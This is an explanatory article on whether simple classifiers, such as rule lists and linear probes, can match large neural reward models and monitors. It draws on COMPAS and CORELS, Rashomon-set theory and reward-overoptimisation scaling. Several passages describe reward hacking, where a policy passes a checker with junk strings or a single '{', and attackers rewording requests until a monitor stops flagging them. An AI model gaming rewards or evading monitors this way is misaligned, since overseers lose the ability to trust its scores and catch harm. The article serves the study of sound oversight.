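# Whether simple classifiers can match complex ones as reward models and oversight monitors

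## Reward models, monitors and what "simple" means

A classifier is a procedure that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into the inbox or the junk folder. Most classifiers turn the input into a number, called the score, and compare it with a cut-off, called the threshold. The score can come from anything from a few written rules to a neural network with billions of weights fitted to examples.

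Developers use classifiers to oversee AI systems at two stages. A reward model scores a system's outputs during training, so that training can push the system towards high scores. A monitor reads the inputs, outputs or internal states of a system in use and flags whatever needs blocking or review. Both are usually large neural networks, so developers are checking one opaque system with another. A simpler classifier would be easier to inspect, but it may make more mistakes. Counting mistakes on a test set isn't enough to compare classifiers, because training tends to find outputs that a reward model wrongly scores highly, and people trying to evade a monitor tend to find what it fails to flag.

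### Training a reward model on comparisons

Nobody has a formula for a helpful reply, but people can say which of two replies they prefer, and they find this much easier than writing an ideal reply. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field. It comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The two answers and the person's preference form one data point.

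The usual way to turn such data into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength *r*, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5 (made-up scores), the gap is 1.5 and the formula gives the recorded choice a probability of 82%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make all the recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's probability, summed over all pairs. This penalty is 0.20 for this pair and would be 1.70 with the two scores swapped, so it is largest when the model scores the rejected answer far above the chosen one.

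Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the common way to build a reward model. Developers take a language model and attach a small linear head, which computes the score by multiplying each number in the network's final internal state by a weight and adding up the products. Liu and colleagues point out that if developers train only the head and leave the network unchanged, they are fitting a logistic regression, on 4,096 numbers in the case of Meta's LLaMA 7B. More often, they retrain the network as well.

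The last step is a very simple formula, and everything hard to interpret happens before it. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a post Lambert wrote for Interconnects in early 2024, shows how odd the results can look. He fed an off-the-shelf reward model growing pieces of one sentence. "I love to walk" scored −0.385, "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305, and "I love to walk the dog, what" scored −0.201. Lambert could see no reason for the changes. Fragments are a somewhat unfair test, because practitioners already knew that unfinished answers get erratic scores, and Lambert assumed that the big laboratories had much better reward models. Still, the earlier scores would not have helped anyone predict the next one.

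### Optimising against the score

The system that writes the answers goes by the name of *policy*. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far, so that training looks for the policy π that maximises

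$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the policy's answer and *r* is the reward model's score. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, typically the policy before reinforcement learning. The number τ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and without it the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

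Best-of-*n* sampling is a cruder way to use the same scores. The policy generates *n* answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. For moderate *n*, this searches less aggressively than reinforcement learning, because it only picks from answers the policy already generates, whereas reinforcement learning can turn an answer the policy almost never gave into its usual one.

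In both cases, optimisation raises a *proxy reward*. To check whether quality rises too, researchers compare the proxy with a *gold reward*, a better but more expensive score. The two often rise together at first. *Overoptimisation* begins when the proxy keeps rising but true quality falls. Researchers have traced this turning point for reward models of several sizes. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting an error in the reward instead of doing the task. A monitor faces the same kind of search, but for low scores, when an attacker repeatedly rewords a request until its score drops below the threshold. The term *optimisation pressure* covers all of these.

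### Monitors and how to grade them

Some monitors are language models that read a transcript and return a verdict. Others are *probes*, small classifiers, often linear, that take as input another network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes as a research tool for seeing which categories are easy to separate using each layer's activations. *LPASS* (2025), a study of finding vulnerabilities in computer code, gives the example of a probe that predicts the number of lines in a piece of code. A monitoring probe predicts, for example, whether a request is harmful.

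Four measures come up whenever people grade such a classifier. *Recall*, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, and it depends heavily on how rare harm is. Suppose that 100 conversations in 100,000 are harmful, and that a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 90 of the harmful ones and raises 999 false alarms, so its precision is about 8%. (Plain accuracy is nearly useless here, since a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.)

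The remaining measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it can be computed without choosing a threshold, but a monitor in use needs one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points this out in a study of systems that describe activations in words. The study computes AUROC within each conversation and then averages the results, which in effect lets the monitor use a different threshold for each conversation, as few real monitors could.

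A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many of the cases it should catch when false positives are limited. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for language-model agents that combined activations with outwardly observable signals. On one test set, the combined monitor reached an AUROC of 0.957. It caught 64% of the cases it should have caught when the threshold was set to keep false positives within 5%, and 74% when the limit was 10%. The target, fixed in advance, was 80% at both limits. The monitor still did better than the baseline without activations.

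### Three things people mean by "simple"

A person who recommends a simple classifier may mean one that a person can read in full, one with few fitted parameters, or one that takes little compute to run. These properties often occur together, which is why one word is used for all three, but a classifier can easily have one without the others.

| Classifier | Readable in full | Few fitted parameters | Cheap to run |
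|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-line list of written rules | Yes | Yes, perhaps none | Usually |
| One-line rule: "the program passes this day-long test" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear probe | No | Yes | Yes, if the network is running anyway |
| Very deep decision tree | No | No | Yes |
| Large neural reward model | No | No | No |

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, drew several of these distinctions. In the strictest sense, he called a model transparent, or *simulatable*, if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the term and adds that the limit is the mental load of following the decision. A model's size matters more than its type. Lipton argued that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural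 network. He also distinguished a model's size from the computation needed to run it, since a decision tree can have a huge number of branches while each input follows only one path through them.

Linear probes are important for AI oversight, but it is hard to say whether they are simple. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports a probe for harmful requests with 5,377 parameters, presumably one weight for each activation plus a constant, whereas a language model has billions. The probe adds almost no computation, because the monitored network has already produced the activations. In preliminary tests it did better than several far larger language models acting as monitors. Yet a person would learn very little from reading all 5,377 numbers. Lipton's weaker notion of transparency requires only that each part of a model have an intuitive explanation, but he noted that this rules out models with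 anonymous inputs, and activations have no obvious meaning. The probe's sum is easy to follow, but the activations in it come from a large network that nobody has deciphered.

Overseers want a classifier to be readable mostly so that it is *auditable*, meaning that a person can trace why it gave a particular score and foresee what else would score well. A short list of rules about ordinary facts allows both. With a probe, a person can trace a score only in the sense of following the arithmetic, and mostly can't foresee what else would score well.

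A readable classifier can still be easy to game. Lipton's example is the American credit score, for which FICO used logistic regression, citing interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve the debt ratio that goes into the score by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. Anyone who can see what the formula rewards can supply it. Seeing this may also help the overseer repair the formula, but that is a separate advantage from robustness.

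### How a more accurate classifier can be the worse reward

Accuracy on fixed data, or *static accuracy*, can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two checkers mark answers to mathematics questions. One is a written rule that accepts 86% of right answers (it misses some in unexpected formats) and 0.5% of wrong ones. The other is a neural network that accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. On a test set where 40% of the answers are right, the rule marks 0.4 × 86% + 0.6 × 99.5% = 94.1% of them correctly, and the neural network marks 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 98% = 96.8% correctly. Anyone choosing by test score would choose the neural network.

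Suppose the neural checker also accepts a certain junk string 30% of the time. The string isn't in the test set, because nobody has yet had a reason to submit it, so the error doesn't affect measured accuracy. Even if one test answer in a thousand were this string, measured accuracy would fall by only about 0.03 percentage points.

Then a policy trains against the checker on hard questions, of which the policy gets 10% right. An honest attempt earns 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.113 on average, while the junk string earns 0.30, so training pushes the policy toward the junk string. If the policy ends up giving only that string, its average reward more than doubles and its share of right answers falls to zero. Under the written rule, an honest attempt earns a little less, about 0.09, but junk earns nothing, and the policy can raise its reward only by getting more answers accepted as right.

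This result depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Honest attempts earn more than junk once the policy gets about 30% of the questions right, so on questions like those in the test set, the flaw would not reward a switch to junk. The example was also built to give this result, which would reverse if the rule had a loophole and the neural checker had none. The pattern does occur in real training, though. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that a policy got past a fine-tuned checker with gibberish or a single "{", while a checker of another design held up.

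For reward models trained on preferences, static accuracy usually means the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the right order. How well this predicts results seems to depend on how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted results in best-of-*n* sampling. In reinforcement learning, it found that results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much a policy improved under reinforcement learning, and was a much poorer guide than accuracy on examples from the training set. That study measured improvement with another reward model, so its "true" quality was also an estimate.

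*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers an explanation that fits both results. A benchmark contains a fixed collection of answers, often from other models. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the current policy's answers, which change during training. A high benchmark score is some evidence of how accurately the reward model will score those answers, but I expect that evidence to weaken the more the policy changes.

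 The same goes for a monitor and the attackers it meets.

Any comparison between a simple classifier and a complex one therefore has to test whether their accuracy differs on fixed data, and whether that gap shrinks, grows or reverses once a policy or an attacker optimises against the classifier.

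## Criminal risk scores and the evidence from tabular data

One of the best-known cases of a simple classifier matching a complicated one comes from American courts. Judges and parole boards often consult a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS, owned by the company Equivant, is among the most used. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes how its core version works. After an arrest, the defendant answers 137 questions, such as whether a parent ever went to prison and how many friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS turns the answers into a number from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Equivant keeps the formula secret.

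In *tabular* data like these, each row is a person and each column is a *feature*, here a fact with an ordinary meaning, such as age or number of earlier offences. Researchers can compare COMPAS scores with later criminal records because the news organisation ProPublica published both for people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014.

### Matching COMPAS with two or three facts

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a simple linear predictor with two features, age and number of prior convictions, did nearly as well as COMPAS with all 137.

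A year earlier, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, had built a classifier that needs no arithmetic at all. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this list for predicting whether someone would face a new charge within two years:

```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male, predict yes
else if age is 21–22 and prior offences are 2–3, predict yes
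else if prior offences are more than 3, predict yes
else predict no
```

The first line that matches a person decides the answer. A man of 19 gets a yes whatever his record, and a woman of 30 with two prior offences gets a no. The lists vary slightly with the training sample. Some had an extra line for ages 23 to 25, and the example that opens the paper has 21 to 23 in its second line. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences, CORELS returned an even shorter list, which gives a yes to anyone with more than three priors or anyone under 25 with two or three, and a no to everyone else. This list was also about as accurate as COMPAS.

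CORELS searches for the list that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ at 0.005, the value used for the list above, an extra rule has to cut the training error by at least half a percentage point to be included. The search is hard because CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, and five of them can be arranged in some 25 billion ways. The algorithm therefore builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total that any extension of an unfinished list could reach. If that total is worse than that of the best complete list so far, it drops the unfinished list and all its extensions. On the Broward County data, it found the best list in about a second and needed about a minute to prove that no other list did better. The proof covers only lists made from those conditions, and only their fit to the training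 data.

To see how the rule lists did on new people, Angelino and colleagues split 6,907 records into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, with medium and high scores counted as a yes. Both figures varied by almost two points from one part to the next, so the half-point gap isn't evidence that the lists are more accurate. Eight other algorithms, including random forests (which combine many decision trees), showed no statistically significant differences either.

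In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated another part of Dressel and Farid's study, in which people recruited online guessed who would reoffend. They also fitted a logistic regression to the five facts the participants saw: sex, age, current charge, and adult and juvenile offences.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule lists | 66.5% | Angelino and colleagues |
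| COMPAS | 66.0% | Angelino and colleagues |
| COMPAS | 65% | Lin and colleagues, for both the original study and their own |
| Logistic regression on five facts | 68% | Lin and colleagues |
| Online participants in the original study | 62% | Lin and colleagues |
| Online participants in the repeat, told after each guess whether it was right | 64% | Lin and colleagues |
| Online participants in the repeat, not told | 62% | Lin and colleagues |

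None of these figures is high. In Lin and colleagues' sample, 48% of people reoffended, so a classifier that always predicted no reoffending would have been right 52% of the time. For violent crime alone, only 11% reoffended, and COMPAS and the logistic regression were both 89% accurate, the same as always predicting no.

Accuracy can also fail to reflect the benefit of adding features. On two data sets from other states, Lin and colleagues gave their logistic regression ten more features about each person, on subjects such as employment and substance use. Its accuracy hardly changed, but it got better at ranking people by risk. Someone choosing whom to supervise first would want those extra features. But a logistic regression on fifteen features still has few fitted parameters, so this result supports using more information and doesn't yet support using a more complex model.

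*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that, judging by its documentation, a person could probably understand it if Equivant published it. The match with COMPAS is therefore between a short public rule and a long secret one. The comparison with random forests and the other algorithms is better evidence on whether simple classifiers can match complex ones.

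ProPublica had accused COMPAS of racial bias, partly because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as risky more often than white ones. The CORELS lists had nearly the same imbalance, although they didn't use race even when it was available. Because the full lists were readable, Angelino and colleagues could point to a likely reason. The rules used age and criminal history, and Black defendants in these data were younger on average and had longer records (4.4 crimes against 2.6). That doesn't make either score fair, but it gives people specific rules to debate.

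A short rule also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. In Rudin's example, staff mistype 1% of entries. About 73% of forms with 130 entries would then contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

### The claim that the trade-off is a myth

Rudin, who also worked on CORELS, concludes from cases like this that it is "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". She makes this claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features. When such data is well prepared, she finds that deep neural networks, boosted decision trees and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

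A large part of Rudin's argument concerns data preparation. In a typical comparison, researchers run several algorithms once on a fixed table. In practice, an analyst looks at the results, fixes problems in the data and runs the algorithm again, and a readable model makes those problems easier to notice. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Correcting the data after reading the models improved performance much more, and the most accurate final models were sparse, meaning they used few features.

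She also cites a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Her team instead entered a readable model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and won a prize from FICO. She reports no difference in performance between the readable and opaque models.

Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, but other researchers have found similar things. Robert Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use only one feature. On most of his sixteen data sets, the best such rule was about as accurate as most learning systems of the time. This is partly because the standard data sets were easy.

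Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies of clinical prediction, where the usual question is whether a patient will develop some condition. The studies contained 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine-learning methods. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUROC was zero. In the other 137, where the testing was more doubtful, machine learning did better by enough to raise an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Rudin had suspected such a pattern, arguing that journals and conferences often reject papers that report no gain, which rewards researchers for tuning their own method carefully and the simple baseline carelessly.

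Results are mixed even on tabular data. Angelino and colleagues also predicted which police searches in New York would turn up a weapon, as about 5% did. Logistic regression and two other methods found the largest share of weapons but had the most false positives. CORELS found fewer weapons and had relatively few false positives. Which is better depends on how much harm a needless search does.

### Rashomon sets

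Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give incompatible accounts of the same crimes. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) use this effect to explain why simple models so often do well.

They start with a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, for example all decision trees up to a certain depth. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose error on the training data is within a margin θ of the lowest error in the class:

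$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

Here $\hat{L}(f)$ is the training error of the model *f*, and $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest training error. If the best tree gets 30% of cases wrong and θ is five percentage points, every tree that gets at most 35% wrong belongs to the set. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the model class that belongs to the set.

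A large set of good models probably contains a simple one, because each simple model in the class has a chance of falling in that set. Suppose a class includes 100,000 simple models, scattered through it at random, and only 0.0053% of the class is good. The chance that all the simple models fall outside the good set is (1 − 0.000053)^100,000, or about 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues allow another 0.5% for an unlucky training sample, and conclude that an analyst who searches only the simple models will find a good one with 99% probability.

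Simple models aren't scattered at random, as the researchers acknowledge. Another theorem drops that assumption and instead requires that every good complex model has a simple one close by, with nearly the same outputs, and that a small change in outputs changes the error only slightly. This is more realistic, since decision trees can approximate many smooth functions. Under these conditions, a larger Rashomon set must contain more simple models. But if every good complex model has a simple neighbour with nearly the same error, then at least one fairly accurate simple model exists however small the set is, and the size of the set affects only how many there are.

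On each of 38 public classification data sets, Semenova and colleagues ran logistic regression, a single decision tree, random forests, boosted trees and a support vector machine (a method that can draw curved boundaries between categories). They couldn't measure the Rashomon ratio for all these kinds of model together, so they estimated it for decision trees of depth seven, sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data and setting θ to 5%.

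Across the 38 data sets, whenever the ratio was large, all five methods had training accuracies within about five points of each other and test accuracies within about five points of their training accuracies. Results varied more when the ratio was small. Every method did well on a data set of banknotes, but the methods differed widely on one that records whether people's eyes were open. This gives practitioners an easy test. If several standard methods all do about equally well, a search for a simple model is probably worth the trouble.

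The ratios described as large in the experiments were only around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent, and the small ones were 10⁻⁴⁰ per cent or less. At a ratio of 3 × 10⁻³⁷ per cent, the lottery argument's 99% guarantee would require about 2 × 10³⁹ simple models, but the 122 conditions in the CORELS study yield fewer than two million ordered sets of three. The lottery calculation therefore can't explain these results. The evidence for the theory is the pattern observed across data sets. A gap of five points between methods would still matter in many uses.

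In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, an earlier version of the work, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) studied what happens as models get more complex. At first, deeper trees reduced the training error while the Rashomon ratio stayed level or rose. After a certain depth, the error barely improved and the ratio fell, because most of the newly available trees were bad. They found this turning point in all 52 data sets they tried, using polynomials instead of trees for the regression problems, and it was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

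### From noisy labels to simpler models

The theory so far gives no way to tell which problems have large Rashomon sets. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose that noise is one cause. Whether a released prisoner is arrested within two years depends partly on chance, such as whether a job comes up. Two people with identical records can therefore have different outcomes, and no model that uses only the records can predict both correctly. The argument from this randomness to simple models has four steps.

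Semenova and colleagues first show that noise in the labels increases the variance of a model's errors. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If each label is then flipped with a probability of 20%, the model is wrong on 26% of the noisy labels, and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19. They prove that the variance rises for every model that does better than chance, and they extend the proof to noise that affects some groups more than others.

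Higher variance then makes training results less trustworthy. For models in the true Rashomon set (the one defined by error on the whole population), they bound the gap between true error and training error with a formula whose main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of training cases and σ² is the largest variance among those models. If σ² goes from 0.09 to 0.19, this term grows by nearly half. A larger bound doesn't prove that the gap itself is larger, and nobody can compute the bound in practice because it depends on the whole population. But when Semenova and colleagues added label noise to four real data sets, the gap between training and held-out error did grow for decision trees of a fixed depth.

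In the third step, a good analyst tests models on data held back from training. On noisy problems, a complex model does much worse on this data than in training, so the analyst uses only simpler models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by letting a standard procedure choose the depth of a decision tree, and it chose shallower trees as the noise increased.

Finally, the simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, meaning that a larger share of its models are good. Allowing deeper trees adds some good models but far more bad ones, so restricting the class to shallow trees removes mostly bad ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it on 19 data sets. The larger share of good models gives the analyst a better chance of finding one that is simpler still.

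They also describe a shorter route from noise to simple models, one that doesn't depend on the analyst. As label noise increases, the models in the Rashomon set tend to disagree more about individual cases, which suggests that the set has become more varied and may include simple models. A calculation shows how noise could let more models in. Suppose a second model is wrong on 15% of the clean labels, five points worse than the model in the example above. After 20% of the labels flip, it is wrong on 29%, which is only three points worse. With a margin of four points, the noise has brought it into the Rashomon set.

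The 2022 experiments also found large ratios on clean data sets, including one of congressional votes, so noise isn't the only cause. Where noise is the cause, it favours the simple model by limiting what any model can achieve. This fits the COMPAS case, where everything tops out somewhere between 62% and 68%. Preferences between chatbot answers are also noisy labels, because people disagree about which answer is better. But that isn't enough reason to expect simple reward models to do well, because the argument compares classes of models on the same features, and a conversation doesn't come with a table of useful features.

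### Text, images and other raw data

Rudin accepts that her claim is weaker for images and speech, where she writes that the choice of algorithm does affect performance. A single pixel provides almost no evidence of whether a picture shows a sparrow, so no short rule about pixels will work. A classifier must first combine thousands of pixels into features such as a beak or a wing, and neural networks are good at learning such combinations. The same objection applies to raw text, where a word's importance depends on the words around it. Semenova and colleagues likewise warn that their stand-in, decision trees of depth seven, may not suit image data.

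For images, Rudin proposes making the last part of the network readable. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. For example, the head, throat and feathers of a clay-coloured sparrow might resemble stored examples from that species. The network adds up these similarities to classify the bird, so the matches a person sees are part of the actual computation. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones her colleagues built them from.

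This classifier would count as interpretable in her sense, because she lets the word's meaning vary by field. However, it isn't simple in any of the three senses that matter for oversight. As with a linear probe, the final sum is easy to follow, but its inputs come from a large network that nobody can read. An image altered to exploit the similarity measure could make the classifier give a wrong answer with a convincing list of matches.

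The evidence from tabular data applies to a reward model or monitor only to the extent that someone can turn text into meaningful features. A short formula may be enough when people or rules can supply those features, but if a neural network has to supply them, most of the complexity remains, along with most of the places where an error can go unnoticed.

### When the score affects what people do

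All the accuracy figures above come from fixed records. Dressel and Farid, Angelino and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Semenova and colleagues tested models on people who weren't trying to get a good score from those models, so none of these studies tested a model under optimisation pressure. Holding back part of the data guards against overfitting, but the people in the held-back part had no more reason to game the model than the others.

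Rudin doubts that preventing people from gaming a score is a good reason to keep it secret, as companies sometimes claim. If people can raise their score without improving what it is supposed to measure, she argues, the designers probably chose the wrong measure, and publishing it would help them find out. Ideally, trying to get a better credit score would make someone a better borrower. Lipton's example of borrowers asking for higher credit limits shows that the FICO score has not always met that standard.

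In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2019) worked out when a score can do what Rudin wants. Suppose a teacher sees only a homework grade and an exam grade. Students divide their time between studying, which raises both grades, and copying homework, which quickly raises the homework grade alone. Copying is the best way to raise the overall score when homework counts for nearly everything, so the teacher has to give the exam enough weight to make studying the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that whenever any reasonable scoring rule (roughly, one in which a better grade never lowers the score) can induce a given pattern of effort, a weighted sum of the grades can too. A more complicated formula therefore has no advantage as an incentive.

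The result doesn't mean that every weighted sum is safe. To choose the weights, the teacher needs to know what students can do with their time and how each activity affects the grades. The weights that best encourage studying may also differ from those that best predict who has learned the most. And if cheating raised both grades faster than studying did, no reasonable rule based on those two grades would make students study. The need to know the options in advance is the main worry for AI training, because developers often discover that a policy can do something only after it has done it.

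Simplifying a score can do harm even if nobody changes their behaviour. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan study scores that decide who gets something desirable, such as a place on a course. A simple score gives the same score to people who differ in ways that matter. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, in their model, for every simple score there is a more complex one that is both more efficient and fairer to a disadvantaged group.

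In an invented example, a course has 100 places and 200 applicants, of whom 100 passed an entrance test. Those who passed have a 60% chance of finishing the course, and those who failed have a 40% chance on average. A score based only on the test admits everyone who passed, and 60 of them finish. But 20 of the people who failed had worked while studying, and they have an 80% chance of finishing. Admitting them along with 80 of those who passed gives 16 + 48 = 64 expected finishers. If 15 of those 20 come from a disadvantaged group that makes up a quarter of the people who passed, the number admitted from that group rises from 25 to about 35, because the test-only score could not distinguish the group's strongest candidates from people who failed for other reasons.

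Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that simplification can turn group membership into useful information. When a score ignores facts on which groups differ, a person's group helps to predict those facts, which gives a decision-maker a reason to hold membership against people. These results show what is possible in principle, but they don't guarantee that an analyst with limited, noisy data will find the better complex score. On the Broward County data, the complex methods were not significantly more accurate than the simple ones.

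How easily people can game a score probably depends less on its length than on the information it uses. Defendants can't change their age, and they can keep their number of prior offences down only by not being caught for new ones. Some COMPAS questions cover things a court may be unable to check, such as how often the defendant has barely enough money to get by. A defendant who knew how the answers affected the score could choose ones that lowered it. So the four-line rule should be harder to game than the long questionnaire, even if the rule is public. A language model in training has far more freedom than a defendant, because it writes the whole answer that the reward model scores.

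## Neural reward models of different sizes under optimisation

Short rules matched complex models on court records, but nobody in those studies was trying to score well. In the best-known result on optimising answers against a reward model, larger reward models did better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) trained neural reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then selected answers, or trained a model to produce answers, that scored highly on each. With larger reward models, the answers' true quality rose higher and began to fall only after more optimisation.

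### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, needed a great many quality judgements to find the point where quality starts to fall. Paying people for these would have been very expensive, so the researchers treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-*n* sampling and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

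One of their examples illustrates this with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest. The top answer's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a sentence about potholes highest. The gold model gave that sentence 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people really want.

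### KL divergence as a measure of optimisation

To compare light optimisation with heavy optimisation, the researchers needed a scale. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the initial one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

The divergence, measured in nats, is the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. A divergence of 4 nats means the new policy's answers are typically e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as before. For best-of-*n*, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives about 1.4 nats for 10 answers and 10 nats for 60,000.

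Their curves use the square root of this number. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a bound that helps explain why. If the gold scores of the initial policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within *K* nats of the initial policy can raise the average gold score by more than σ√(2*K*). Raising the average by one standard deviation therefore requires at least half a nat, and raising it by two requires at least two nats.

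KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-*n* to get the same improvement. Some of that divergence may not improve either score, because it includes every change in the policy's answers, even changes of wording that don't affect quality.

### The fitted curves

Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the initial policy's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

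$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it. For best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β).

Suppose that a small and a large reward model both have an α of 0.8, and that β is 0.20 for the small one and 0.16 for the large one. (These values are invented.) The formula then gives the following gold scores:

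| Answers sampled (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score, small model | Gold score, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

The small and large reward models give nearly the same results when choosing among 10 answers. The small model's results peak at about 150 answers and get worse with more. The large model's results improve up to about 1,400 answers and then decline too, but at 60,000 answers they are only 7% below their peak, compared with 34% for the small model.

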